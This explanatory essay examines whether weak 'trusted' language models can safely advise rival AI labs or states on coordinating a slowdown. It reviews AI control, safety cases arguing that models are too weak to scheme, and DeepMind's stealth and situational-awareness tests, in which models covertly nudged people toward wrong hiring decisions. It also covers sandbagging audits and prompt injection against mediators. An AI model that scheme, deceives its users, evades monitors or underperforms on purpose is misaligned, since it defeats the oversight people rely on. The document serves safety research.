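# Weak but trusted language models as advisers on coordination

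## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text and produces text in response to a request. People use such models to summarise documents, draft letters and get advice. Some people who worry that AI development is moving too fast to be safe also want to use them as coordination aids, which are systems that help several parties find, make or keep an agreement. They usually have in mind an agreement between rival AI companies, or rival states, to build more powerful AI more slowly.

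A capable AI system with hidden aims could bias its advice on how fast AI should develop, and its users might never notice. The proposal is to rely only on models too weak to deceive them in this way, so that users could trust the advice without having to know whether the model's goals are good.

### Two developers who would both rather go slower

*LLMs as Trusted Mediators*, an untested sketch that its author drafted with the model Claude Opus 4.5, describes two hypothetical leading developers, Lab A and Lab B, whose managers all think an uncontrolled race is dangerous. Both labs would prefer to slow down together. But if either lab slowed down alone, it would lose customers, staff and influence to the other, perhaps permanently, and the managers of both labs can see this. So both labs keep going at full speed and end up with the outcome they like less. This is an old problem in game theory,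 and climate talks and nuclear disarmament have the same structure.

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the structure. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to Lab A and the second is its value to Lab B.

| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows down | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Lab A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let p be the probability that Lab A's managers assign to Lab B slowing down. Slowing down is then worth 4p to Lab A, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2. Slowing down is the better choice only if p is above 2/3. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both labs want to slow down together, and the only obstacle is that they lack enough confidence in each other.

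Now raise the value of racing while the other lab holds back from 3 to 5. Racing is worth 3p + 2, which is more than 4p even when p is 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance cannot fix it, because a lab that was certain of its rival's restraint would still race. An agreement would need something that changes the payoffs, such as inspections with a penalty for cheating. (A certain penalty worth 2 points brings back the table above.)

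How an adviser could help the labs depends on which game they are in. Better communication may be enough in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to check compliance, so an adviser that only talks is of limited use. Neither lab can be sure which game its rival is playing.

Negotiating directly is also risky for the labs. A lab that admits it could accept a six-month pause shows its rival how far it can be pushed. It would like to offer to pause if its rival does, but it cannot tell whether the rival's answer is sincere. And if the talks fail, each lab has still learned more about the other's real position.

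### Why AI advice looks attractive

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, makes the general case for AI help with problems like this one. (Forethought is a research nonprofit that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI.) Negotiators run short of time, have too many parties to hear, or cannot exchange information openly, so they miss deals that everyone would have liked. Software that processes text quickly and keeps information confidential could ease all these constraints. It could also search many possible agreements and work out what different coalitions might think of each. In other cases, such as a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would accept a deal if they could trust the others to keep it. For these, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest AI arms inspectors, which could examine sensitive material without leaking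 it.

Much of their argument concerns timing. They expect the market to supply most valuable applications soon after each becomes feasible, so deliberate effort might bring a fashionable one forward by only weeks or months, and a neglected one by perhaps years. While AI is improving fast, they think even a small shift could matter a great deal, because a capability that reduces a risk might then arrive before the risk does. A team can also build a helpful tool without anyone else's consent, whereas delaying a dangerous one often requires a consensus that doesn't exist. They acknowledge that coordination tools could help a small clique hold on to power, and that tools for making binding commitments could be used for extortion or lock in choices that people make before they know enough.

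For Lab A and Lab B, the tool might look like the mediator sketched in *LLMs as Trusted Mediators*. Each lab sends its true position, encrypted, to a language model running on sealed hardware that even its owner cannot inspect. The model reports either that a deal is possible, with the minimum conditions, or that none is. If there is none, the system deletes everything, and neither lab learns why the talks failed. Existing cryptographic protocols can compute a joint result from secret inputs, but they suit well-defined functions. A lab might accept a pause on large training runs if its competitors do, with an exception for safety research, and deciding what counts as safety research takes interpretation. The mediator does not enforce the deal, so *LLMs as Trusted Mediators* relies on separate inspections, reports and sanctions for that. The paper also suggests that, since the model might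 be biased, the parties could use a simpler and more verifiable one for the core of the job, which points towards the weak-adviser proposal.

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber hopes that AI advisers could do more than improve bargaining. He argues that, under three conditions, they would warn against an intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which AI systems build ever more capable AI systems) if it really is dangerous, and humanity could coordinate around the warning. The first condition is that people turn to AI systems for advice and trust them. The second is that this trust is well placed, because the advisers use reliable methods for working out what is true. The third is that the advisers share enough of those methods for different advisers, and the people who use them, to trust one another's reasoning.

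The argument depends on common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it too. Lab A's managers may already believe that racing is dangerous, but they would also learn that Lab B's managers have heard the same from a source both sides trust. In the assurance game, this knowledge pushes p above the threshold. Goldhaber imagines a supermajority of the public discovering that it agrees and halting the race by agreeing openly. He also imagines advisers explaining the strategic situation to all governments alike and helping to design the hardware and institutions for verifying a deal. He insists that nobody may build the conclusion into the advisers beforehand. An adviser instructed to recommend a slowdown would lose the trust that made it useful, and he allows that good advisers might not recommend one.

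This is plausible as a conditional claim, at least where the obstacle is a lack of confidence. Labs in a prisoner's dilemma could agree on every fact and still race, unless the advisers' help with verification changed the payoffs. Meeting the conditions is the hard part, as Goldhaber acknowledges. He assumes that the advisers produce good answers, and his own reasons for scepticism include sycophancy, bias, and the possibility that building advisers that deserve trust may take much longer than building ones that are merely smarter.

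### The circularity worry

The plan risks being circular when the goal is to slow AI development. Many of those who want a slowdown want more time to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, because nobody has solved it for very capable systems. If coordinating a slowdown takes a highly capable adviser, and nobody can safely rely on one until alignment is solved, then people would have to solve alignment before they could get the extra time to work on it. A trustworthy adviser would become available only after the period in which people needed it.

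The circle depends on two assumptions. One is that alignment is all or nothing, when a system might be reliable enough for one job and not for another. The other is that the order of events is fixed, which Cotton-Barratt questions in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*. The philosopher William MacAskill had placed a solution to alignment before reasonably good global governance. Cotton-Barratt asked why, and called it "pretty up in the air" which to aim for first, since reaching either would help with the other. His own guess was to get important use out of AI systems early, then establish good governance, and then use the resulting slack to take the harder parts of alignment slowly.

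That removes the circularity, provided that the early AI systems are safe to use before anyone has dealt with the harder parts of alignment. He does not say in his comment what would make them safe. Anyone who follows this sequence needs a reason to trust the adviser that does not depend on having solved those harder parts, because the adviser is meant to help gain time to solve them.

### Scheming, and two grounds for trust

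The danger at issue is scheming, which here means that an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, while appearing to cooperate. An adviser would be scheming if it saw that a clause in a draft treaty would weaken the treaty, preferred a weak treaty, and recommended the clause as harmless. It would not be scheming if it only misread the clause, flattered its user, or openly refused a request. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen finds the definition of scheming "pretty unclear" and dependent on context. He thinks AI systems will always be scheming on some definitions, while on others the idea seems narrow and unnatural. The definition here is fairly narrow, since it requires both an unintended goal and concealment.

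Harm from scheming therefore takes two things, a bad goal and the ability to act on it unnoticed. Put as probabilities:

P(serious harm from scheming) = P(bad goals) × P(serious covert harm, given bad goals)

A user can be reassured about either factor. Evidence that a model's goals are good lowers the first factor. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which its author adapted from a document for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned", though the title indicates that the author does not think this settles the matter for later models. Most evidence about a model's goals comes from watching how it behaves, however, and a capable schemer would behave well while people watched.

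Trust from inability concerns the second factor. It is confidence in a model based on what the model cannot do, rather than on evidence about its goals. Suppose testers could establish that a certain model, even if it had bad goals, would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing serious harm covertly in a given job. The risk from scheming would then be at most 1 in 1,000, whatever its goals were. A user who put the chance of bad goals at 1 in 5 could lower that limit to 1 in 5,000, but the argument does not need this estimate, which nobody knows how to make precisely.

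*Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the general reason to expect a model's weakness to protect people. Risk grows with capability in several ways at once. A more capable model is better able to gradually undermine computer security or safety research during ordinary use, and it has a better chance of escaping its developer's control. Even after escaping, a model would need to be far more capable to take power from humans. The developer's precautions can also raise the level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous. This implies that below some level, which depends on the setting, a model with bad goals could make little progress towards them.

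### The proposal in its clearest form

The clearest short statement of the idea comes from the discussion under *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches*, which Forethought published on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2026. The article describes six kinds of AI tool, from quick facilitation of group decisions to confidential monitoring of agreements, and deals at some length with misuse by people, such as colluding companies and coup plotters. A commenter pointed out a different danger. If AI systems negotiate for people, settle their disputes, monitor their deals and build up profiles of their preferences, then a misaligned or manipulated AI layer could be a powerful means of influence or control.

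The respondent conceded that the concern was significant but was more worried, at least for now, about outside adversaries manipulating the tools than about misaligned systems scheming. Many of the applications could work with systems not much stronger than existing ones, while a misaligned system would need to be significantly more capable to scheme effectively. Weaker forms of misalignment might occur, but the respondent saw these as much the same as systems not being good enough yet.

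The proposal is a few hedged sentences in a comment thread, with no supporting evidence, and anyone who wants to act on it needs more than it states. A rough version of the full argument follows. The first three premises come from the reply, and the others are added because the conclusion does not follow without them.

1. Many useful coordination tasks need models only a little stronger than those of spring 2026. Trials could show this, if people reach more or better agreements with such models than without them.
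2. Effective scheming needs considerably more capability than that. This would be false if models of that strength could already mislead their users in ways that matter and go unnoticed.
3. Whatever misalignment the weaker models do have amounts to ordinary unreliability, so that ordinary testing and correction can deal with it.
4. People can tell whether a particular model is still too weak to scheme effectively.
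5. The tasks that weak models can do include the ones that a slowdown depends on.
6. The situation lasts long enough to be of use, or the help leaves something behind that outlasts it.

Together, the first two premises mean that the usefulness threshold (the lowest capability at which a model improves a given task) is below the scheming threshold (the capability above which harmful scheming can no longer be ruled out in a given setting). The respondent claimed this for "a lot of" the applications, and it could hold for some but not others. The claim is weakest where usefulness and scheming require the same skills. For example, a good negotiating adviser has to work out what people want, what they are hiding and how they will react to an offer, and an adviser trying to mislead them would need to know much the same.

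The fifth premise matters most for Lab A and Lab B. If they are in an assurance game, a modest model that helps each side understand the other might be all they need. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, they need verification. The Forethought article places confidential monitoring among the technically difficult tools, because the really useful versions may require very high reliability.

The respondent worried more about outside manipulation than about scheming. The premises leave manipulation out because a model's weakness does not protect against it. A model too weak to deceive its users may also fail to notice when one of them is deceiving it.

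## What does "trusted" mean in AI control, and does it carry over to advice?

The idea of trusting a model because it is weak comes from AI control, which is research on using AI systems safely even if alignment has failed and some of them are working against their users. In *AI Control*, an introductory talk, Phuong assumes that every running copy of the model is misaligned and requires the system as a whole to be safe anyway.

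### How control researchers sort models

Anyone who plans this way needs to know which models might be scheming. The Alignment Forum post *untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models*, from the time of GPT-4, argues that basically the only cautious way to find out was to measure whether a model can do the planning that scheming requires. A model that can't is surely not scheming, so weak models end up trusted, while strong models end up untrusted because they might be. In control work, trusted models mainly check untrusted models' output, because they are much cheaper than human reviewers.

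A reader of the post asked whether "trusted" meant aligned. The reply was that it meant being sure a model isn't "egregiously unaligned", in the sense of trying to defeat safety measures to grab power. A capable model with excellent goals therefore stays untrusted until someone can show that its goals are excellent. Because the word describes the evidence people have about a model, one model can be trusted and another untrusted even if their goals are identical.

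### What carries over

In AI control, a model is trusted because it is weak, and that reasoning also applies to advice. Particular test results may not carry over, though, because control researchers mostly worry about models that sabotage code or escape their developers. An adviser could do harm with a few misleading sentences, which may take less skill, so testers would have to show again for each advisory job that the model is too weak to do harm.

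*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) suggests how ability matters in advice. It uses a standard economic model in which an adviser knows a number, the user must act on it, and the adviser wants the user to act as if the number were higher by a fixed amount. Theory predicts that such an adviser will be deliberately vague, naming only a range. Across 39,569 messages from eight language models, the weaker models never worked out the right ranges, even with a hint about how many there were. The stronger models did with the same hint, and the best of them stated the ranges exactly in 84 to 99 percent of its messages.

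Without the hint, models in both groups did something much simpler and added their bias to the true number. If the number is 40 and the bias is 5, the adviser reports 45. A user who knows about the bias subtracts 5 and loses nothing, but a user who doesn't know will act on 45. So a model with no strategic skill can still give slanted advice, although the slant is crude enough for someone to find and correct. (Vagueness usually didn't pay in this set-up, so the experiment leaves open how the stronger models would behave where it did.)

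Using a trusted model for advice also means giving up some capability for safety. Phuong expects the best trusted model to keep falling further behind the models that companies want to deploy, until it does little useful work. However, *AIs at the current capability level may be important* predicts that trusted models will become a lot more capable.

In AI control, the untrusted model does the difficult work and the trusted one only checks it, whereas a weak adviser has to do the work itself. But a checker has to keep up with ever stronger models, while an adviser's task like comparing two drafts of a treaty doesn't get harder every year.

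### Narrow questions and open ones

A checker might have to say whether a program does anything outside its instructions, and it can answer with a yes, a no or a score. Nobody can list beforehand the possible answers to a question an adviser might get, such as how Lab A should respond to Lab B's offer. If the adviser answers with a ten-page memo, the memo can mislead by what it leaves out or puts first, even if every sentence in it is true, whereas a yes-or-no answer can mislead only by being wrong.

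Designers can often narrow the question. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, describe two people who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a model and a prompt, and allow only whole numbers of a fixed size as inputs and the words "first" and "second" as outputs. Lab A and Lab B could likewise ask whether a draft permits training runs above a certain size, and accept only "yes", "no" or "unclear". *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* proposes a similar approach for larger projects, in which specialised systems would each monitor or assess one part of a plan and report to people.

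But a question with a short answer can still be broad. "Should our country sign this treaty?" takes a yes or a no, yet answering it needs as much judgement as writing the ten-page memo. When people break a strategy into small questions, they still have to choose the questions and combine the answers, which may be most of the work. If a job divides well, the open-endedness of advice only changes the design. Otherwise it weakens the proposal, because the people who wanted help have to do the part that needs the most judgement themselves.

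### Rivals who must trust the same system

An AI company that uses a trusted model for checking decides for itself whether to trust it. The company can run its own tests, it often knows how the model was trained, and it doesn't have to convince a competitor. Lab A and Lab B would both have to trust a coordination aid they share, and one of them may have built it.

States already refuse each other's models. In October 2026 the United States barred its federal civilian agencies from using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Chan (2026), in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*, reported that the American objections included servers in China and the risk of China obtaining sensitive data. China criticised the ban (ABC News, *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*, 2026). These objections are unrelated to scheming and would also apply to a much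 weaker model on the same servers.

Rivals also have reason to worry about favouritism. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that created them. A developer could go further and deliberately train a model to favour its side in negotiations. Trust from inability does not protect against this, because people would do the planning and the model would only have to carry out the plan.

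Shumailov and colleagues would have the parties agree on the model, the prompt, the limits on inputs and outputs, and who runs the system. They also assume that somebody has vetted the model for known backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working prototype of this kind that runs the model in a sealed part of a processor. To check that the processor is running the program everyone approved, a party sends it a fresh random number. The processor signs this number together with a digital fingerprint of the code it is running, and the party compares that fingerprint with the approved program's.

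The parties then have to trust the manufacturer of the processor, such as Intel or Nvidia, but not the server or each other. That might be acceptable to two American companies but not to a Chinese ministry. The signature only proves which program is running, so the parties still need another reason to think the model inside it is fair. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that countries could build such a system together. Its example is an "evaluations bot" for testing AI models when neither country would trust the other's inspectors.

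This looks like a design problem when the parties are companies, since they could choose a small model whose inner workings are public and each test their own copy. But it is a weakness in the proposal for hostile states, at least until there is hardware that both sides trust.

### Parties who gain by fooling the adviser

The people who run a checker want it to be right, but the parties to a negotiation want a good deal and may be able to get one by fooling the adviser. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, the newsletter version of its article on six coordination tools, mentions lying and prompt injection (planting text that a model will mistake for an instruction). Forethought notes that, because of known impossibility theorems, a party will sometimes benefit from misstating its position to a mediator unless the mediator gives up many good deals. A designer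 can still try to make such occasions rare, or hard for the parties to recognise.

People can lie to human mediators too, but they can't practise on a copy of the mediator first. Shumailov and colleagues point out that checking a sealed system fully is practical only if its model and software are public. They also warn that anyone with a copy of a public model can take their time searching for inputs that fool it. So making a shared adviser's model and software public lets rivals trust it, but also makes it easier for them to cheat.

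Duddu and He tested their prototype against attackers who know its defences and adapt to them, and report that it leaked almost nothing. However, these defences keep what the parties submit secret without checking whether it is true, so Lab A could still lie about its limit. If the parties could read each other's submissions, they would catch some lies but lose the confidentiality that made the mediator attractive.

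This weakens the proposal more than it changes the design, because a model too weak to deceive its users is probably also easier for them to deceive.

### Mistakes that nobody can count

Testers can try a checker on cases whose answers they already know. Suppose it makes no mistakes on 300 representative cases. If its true error rate were 1 percent, it would get all 300 right only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the testers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. A government that follows one recommendation about one treaty has only a single case, and no agreed way to judge whether the advice was good. If the talks collapse, the advice may have been bad, or the talks might have failed with any advice.

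*From Checker to Forecaster* (2026) is about recommendations that an evaluator has to judge before the outcome is known, such as which business a founder should start. The outcome comes late, may stay private, and may be visible only through a rough substitute. The paper proposes ranking the options by fixed rules, using the record of similar past cases and only the evidence available at the time. This makes the judgement consistent, but it is still a provisional forecast. The method would also help less with an AI slowdown than with a new business, because there are many past businesses to compare and no past agreement between rival states to slow AI.

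Goldhaber concedes that it may be too hard to confirm that an AI adviser's recommendations are wise. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* asks what AI systems would need before people could hand over nearly all decisions about AI risk to them. Besides not scheming, the systems would need sound judgement in areas where feedback is poor or absent, and Redwood Research suggests the level of top human experts as a reasonable target. A weak adviser with a smaller job could manage with less than that, but the target shows that advising on strategy takes much better judgement than checking another model's outputs.

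The same problem affects the argument about scheming, because harm is easiest to hide where nobody could recognise it. Getting a bad strategy past a user probably takes less skill than getting a faulty program past a tester, so the scheming threshold is likely to be lower for advice that nobody can check. The model would still have to work out which bad advice served its goals, which isn't easy either. This difference between checking and advising weakens the proposal more than any other, and redesigning the adviser does little about it. People can only avoid using the adviser for questions where they would never find out that it was wrong.

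### What "trusted" leaves out

A model that is trusted in the control sense may still be bad at its job. It may misread a clause, or favour whichever party writes better English. Parties about to make a binding agreement need it to be accurate and neutral as well. Forethought thinks people will want a lot of confidence that an AI arbitrator is impartial before they accept its rulings on anything important, and that the full version of such a tool would need to be fairer than AI systems can yet be.

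Computer security uses "trusted" in an older sense that is closer to what these parties want. When Shumailov and colleagues call a model a trusted third party, they mean that the parties can rely on it to give the right answer and keep their secrets. Such a model has to be capable enough for the task. In control, a model is usually called trusted because it is incapable of something, so people who move between the two fields could easily mistake evidence that a model is weak for evidence that it is reliable.

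None of this counts against the claim that a weak model won't scheme. It mainly means that the parties would need separate tests for accuracy and neutrality. To test neutrality, they could swap the names of Lab A and Lab B and see whether the answer changes. Demanding more accuracy often means demanding a more capable model, which conflicts with the proposal's limit on capability.

### From checking a draft to recommending a strategy

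Comparing a draft with terms the parties have already agreed is the advisory job most like checking. Both sides have the documents, and the model can point to the clause that departs from the terms, so a person can confirm each discrepancy in minutes. Testers can alter old drafts and count how many changes the model finds. Who built the model hardly matters if each side can run a different one and compare the results.

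Checking an institution's public claims against its internal records is nearly as good. Forethought thinks AI systems can already do this fairly reliably, and nobody has to treat them as infallible, because people would still review the most important irregularities. Developers could practise on released documents from past scandals, such as the emails of the energy company Enron. The job becomes much harder when the institution doctors its records.

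Summarising what the participants in a negotiation think is less like checking. Each participant can say whether the summary misstates their own view, but if the interviews were private, they can't tell what it leaves out of the others' views. Proposing a compromise is even less like checking, since several proposals might be reasonable and each might suit one party better.

Recommending a national strategy on AI is the task least like checking. The question is open, rival governments won't agree on what a neutral answer would be, and the results may take years to appear and still not show whether the advice was good. Redwood Research doubts that methods based mostly on control could work for a task like this. It also points out that people could make the strategic choices themselves and use AI systems for other tasks. A government might use a weak model to find out what a draft treaty would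 commit it to, and let its own officials decide whether to sign.

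## How can anyone show that a model is too weak to scheme?

The proposal only works if people can tell whether a particular model is still too weak to scheme effectively. AI developers can argue this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm in a particular setting. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, sketched how to write one about scheming. They split the risk into three factors:

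P(harm from scheming) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it schemes, if it can) × P(harm, if it schemes)

The second factor depends on the model's goals, and they thought the evidence about goals was too immature to support a safety case by itself. The first and third factors each lead to an inability argument. A developer can argue that a model can't scheme, because it couldn't work out that someone with opposing aims has power over it and then decide to play along or get around them. Or the developer can argue that the model can't do harm, because its schemes would fail even if nobody tried to stop them.

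Balesni and colleagues count persuasion among the possible harms, for example when a model convinces its developer's leaders to test less strictly. An adviser might be persuasive enough to do this and still be unable to scheme, because it would never form the plan. The risk also depends on the model's job, since a very persuasive model that only sorts documents into categories has no way to use its persuasiveness.

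### Google DeepMind's argument

At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, made an inability argument about actual models. They released it in May 2025 and published it in conference proceedings in July 2026. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
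2. The tested models lack at least one of these.
3. So the tested models could not cause severe harm by scheming, even if they were misaligned.

The argument for the first premise is that a scheming model needs some situational awareness and stealth. It can't choose a strategy that would work unless it understands where it is running and who is watching, and it has to look trustworthy while it acts. To decide how much stealth it needs, Phuong and colleagues compare the model to an employee. They argue that checks such as code review and security monitoring have historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies. If companies oversee AI systems at least as closely, and AI systems resemble people in the relevant ways, a scheming model would need the stealth of a very skilled person, which they put at the 95th percentile of human ability.

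Because severe harm takes both stealth and awareness, showing that a model lacks either one is enough. The argument holds for a model and its immediate successors as long as the model passes fewer than four of the five stealth tests or fewer than nine of the eleven awareness tests. This rule is lenient, since a model that passed every stealth test and eight awareness tests would still count as safe. Phuong and colleagues admit that the exact limits are somewhat arbitrary.

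### The tests and the results

The team tested seven models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Pro and Deep Think, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek R1. In the stealth tests, they told each model to pursue a hidden aim alongside its official task, to measure ability rather than inclination. To pass, a model had to beat the better half of the people who tried the same test. The argument is about the top 5 percent of people, but too few people took the tests to measure that.

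| Ability tested | People compared | Results | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealing an act over several steps | 5 | Best model 65 out of 100, people 76 | None |
| Nudging a person towards a wrong decision | 34 | Models 43 to 45% success, people 32% | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
| Judging when breaking rules pays, over a long task | 5 | Deep Think 49 out of 100, other models 30 to 46 | Deep Think |
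| Acting subtly under a monitor that sees everything but makes mistakes | 18 | Models below 16% success, people 56% | None |
| Working out where oversight is incomplete | 7 | Best models 34 to 35% success | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

In the awareness tests, a model worked on a simulated computer with an unexplained limit on what the model could do. To finish its task, it had to notice the limit and learn enough about its own set-up to deal with it. A success rate above 20 percent counted as a pass. Models passed three of these tests: noticing that a tool was unavailable, consulting records of their own earlier work, and understanding their file permissions. Four of the other tests were never solved by any model, and the remaining four were each solved by only one. When the testers told the models about the relevant settings, success rates rose dramatically, so the models had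 mostly failed to notice the limits and could deal with them once they knew.

The totals depend on whether one counts the tests passed by any model or only those passed by the best single model. On stealth, Phuong and colleagues report 2 of 5, although their detailed results also mark Deep Think as passing the rule-breaking test. With that pass included, the models together passed three tests, but no single model passed more than two. On awareness, both counts give 3 of 11, because Deep Think passed every test that any model passed. Some accounts give 2 of 11, which is the best score without Deep Think (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each passed two). On all these counts the models stay below the limits, by a wide margin on awareness and a narrower one on stealth. The team has no results on the decision test for Deep Think or for any other company's model.

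### The test closest to advice

In the decision test, a model that was supposed to help a person choose between job applicants secretly tried to make them pick the less qualified one. Of the participants with a neutral assistant or none, 97 percent chose correctly. When a Gemini model sabotaged the choice, 43 to 45 percent chose wrongly without becoming suspicious. Human researchers playing the saboteur got this result 32 percent of the time, but the difference between models and people was not statistically significant.

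This resembles slanted advice, and it poses a difficulty for the weak-adviser proposal. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lighter model, did as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the transcripts showed no sophisticated strategy. The models tended to reframe the facts, whereas the human saboteurs sometimes lied and got caught. The models also benefited from answering quickly. When the testers slowed Gemini 2.5 Pro down, its rate of undetected success fell by 8 percentage points, which was most of its lead over people. Phuong and colleagues concluded that influencing people under time pressure is surprisingly easy.

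We can trust a model for being too weak to scheme only if the chance of serious covert harm is very small, but in this test the chance of a covert wrong decision was more than 4 in 10. A wrong choice in a hiring experiment isn't severe harm, and a minister with several weeks and a staff would be harder to fool than a hurried participant. But the result suggests that a weaker adviser may be about as good at misleading people as a stronger one.

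The testers also told the models what to aim for. An adviser scheming on its own would have to work out which clause of a treaty served its goals and hide that it had those goals, which probably takes much more ability than slanting an answer on request. A weak adviser may well be able to mislead people already, so trust in it has to rest mainly on its inability to scheme.

### Oversight that an adviser may not have

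The comparison with employees fits a programmer better than an adviser. A programmer's changes usually go through review before they take effect, but a head of government who privately asks a model for advice may be the only person who sees the answer, and has asked because they don't know it. The model then needs only enough stealth to deceive one reader. It could do that even if it failed most of DeepMind's stealth tests, so the first premise no longer holds and poor stealth results are much less reassuring.

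The sealed mediator proposed for Lab A and Lab B has even less oversight, because deleting everything after failed talks leaves reviewers nothing to examine. Its narrow output limits what it could do, but if it falsely reported that no deal was possible, neither lab could easily find out.

People can supply some of the missing oversight. A government could keep a record of the advice, have a second official read it, and put the same question to a model from another developer. Human advisers face similar checks from colleagues and rivals. Anyone making an inability argument for an adviser would have to specify checks like these and test whether the model can evade them. For the mediator, this would mean giving up some secrecy, or at least running many rehearsals with invented positions for which the testers know the correct outcome.

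### What the external reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of the argument from outside Google. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months and had little contact with DeepMind. They used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method for finding any credible doubt that could change an argument's conclusion. Each reviewer first read the argument alone. The team then checked its logic, modelled the system, traced ways the system could cause harm, weighed the test results and built three counter-arguments. To guard against confirmation bias, they set out to show that the system was not safe to use.

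The reviewers had trouble establishing what DeepMind's argument covers. DeepMind does not define severe harm, so they chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. DeepMind also does not say whether the "model" includes scaffolding such as memory and tools, who would use it, or who would check its work. Its headline claim covers every kind of severe harm from a misaligned model, but the supporting argument covers only scheming.

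The reviewers cite two accidents as evidence against the first premise. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 faulty software lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Both accidents required only access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks, not stealth.

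Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, and nobody was scheming in either case. But the CrowdStrike accident shows that one bad change can get past ordinary checks and do enormous damage, so a schemer with the right access might need less skill than DeepMind assumes. The objection is weaker for an adviser that has no access to such systems and can act only through the people it persuades.

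The reviewers' criticism of the awareness tests matters more for advice. Nine of the eleven test much the same thing: whether a model notices that it must change a setting to finish its task. Barrett and colleagues therefore count about three distinct tests. They add that a model can acquire awareness in use, from its instructions, its memory or the documents that people give it. A model advising on a treaty would learn a good deal about its surroundings even if it never explored them, because its users would have to tell it who is negotiating, what each side wants and how they will use its advice. DeepMind's own testers found that models did much better once somebody told them about their situation.

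The reviewers judged the evidence for each claim by asking whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. They reached the same conclusions about its awareness.

They also doubt that behavioural tests alone could be enough for a system capable of severe harm, where engineers typically want failure probabilities of around one in a billion. If 300 faultless cases are good evidence of an error rate below 1 percent, then showing a rate below one in a billion would take about 3 billion. That standard makes sense for a system that could cause a disaster by itself, but it seems excessive for a model that compares two drafts and leaves a person to confirm each difference.

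In their first reading, Barrett and colleagues also wondered whether this was an inability argument, since it relies on human oversight. Balesni and colleagues say an inability argument should hold even if nobody tries to stop the model, and they call an argument that relies on people's precautions a control argument. The doubt is fair. Because the argument relies on oversight, its conclusion applies to a model in a particular workplace, and nobody can extend it to a new job without checking the oversight there.

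Some evidence remains that particular models could not cause severe harm by scheming while a company supervised them much like its staff. It doesn't show that they can be trusted to advise a president. In fairness to DeepMind, the reviewers judged its argument by the standard for deciding whether to put a system into use, and they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the argument for that or meant it as research. They praised how explicit the argument was and attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

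### When testers don't bring out a model's best

A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to draw it out. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites an observation by Apollo Research, which studies scheming, that models that fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed with better elicitation. A developer's result is therefore a lower bound on what its model can do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) notes that outsiders with better scaffolding, more computing power or different ideas may get better results, and recommends that developers publish their own results as lower bounds, with the test conditions.

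DeepMind's elicitation was modest. The team looked for good prompts for the Gemini models and reused the best ones for the other models, and says it is less confident in the other models' results. Balesni and colleagues think strong elicitation would probably require the best available scaffolding, repeated rounds of finding and fixing the model's mistakes, and, where possible, further training on correct examples.

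Rival labs would have a particular reason to insist on thorough testing. If Lab A built the shared adviser and tested it halfheartedly, the model would look weaker, and therefore safer, than it is. Lab B would want to run its own tests, with at least as much effort as Lab A and the same scaffolding the adviser would have in use.

### Could a weak model fail on purpose?

A model might also sandbag, or underperform on purpose. DeepMind took no measures against this, and testers have had trouble spotting it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train five models, two of which sandbagged, and asked a second team to identify those two. After 160 person-hours, the second team had classified only one of the five models correctly. Even when it was then allowed to train the models, it classified only two correctly.

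However, training on a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models. This training sometimes improved honest models too, so it was a poor way to detect sandbagging. That matters less for an inability argument, which mostly depends on how well the model can do, whatever the reason for its earlier score. A more important limitation is that Taylor and colleagues used tests with clear right answers, and models that other people had trained to underperform. Such models may be easier to restore than a model that sandbags for reasons of its own. Testers may also find it hard to write a correct demonstration for an open question of strategy.

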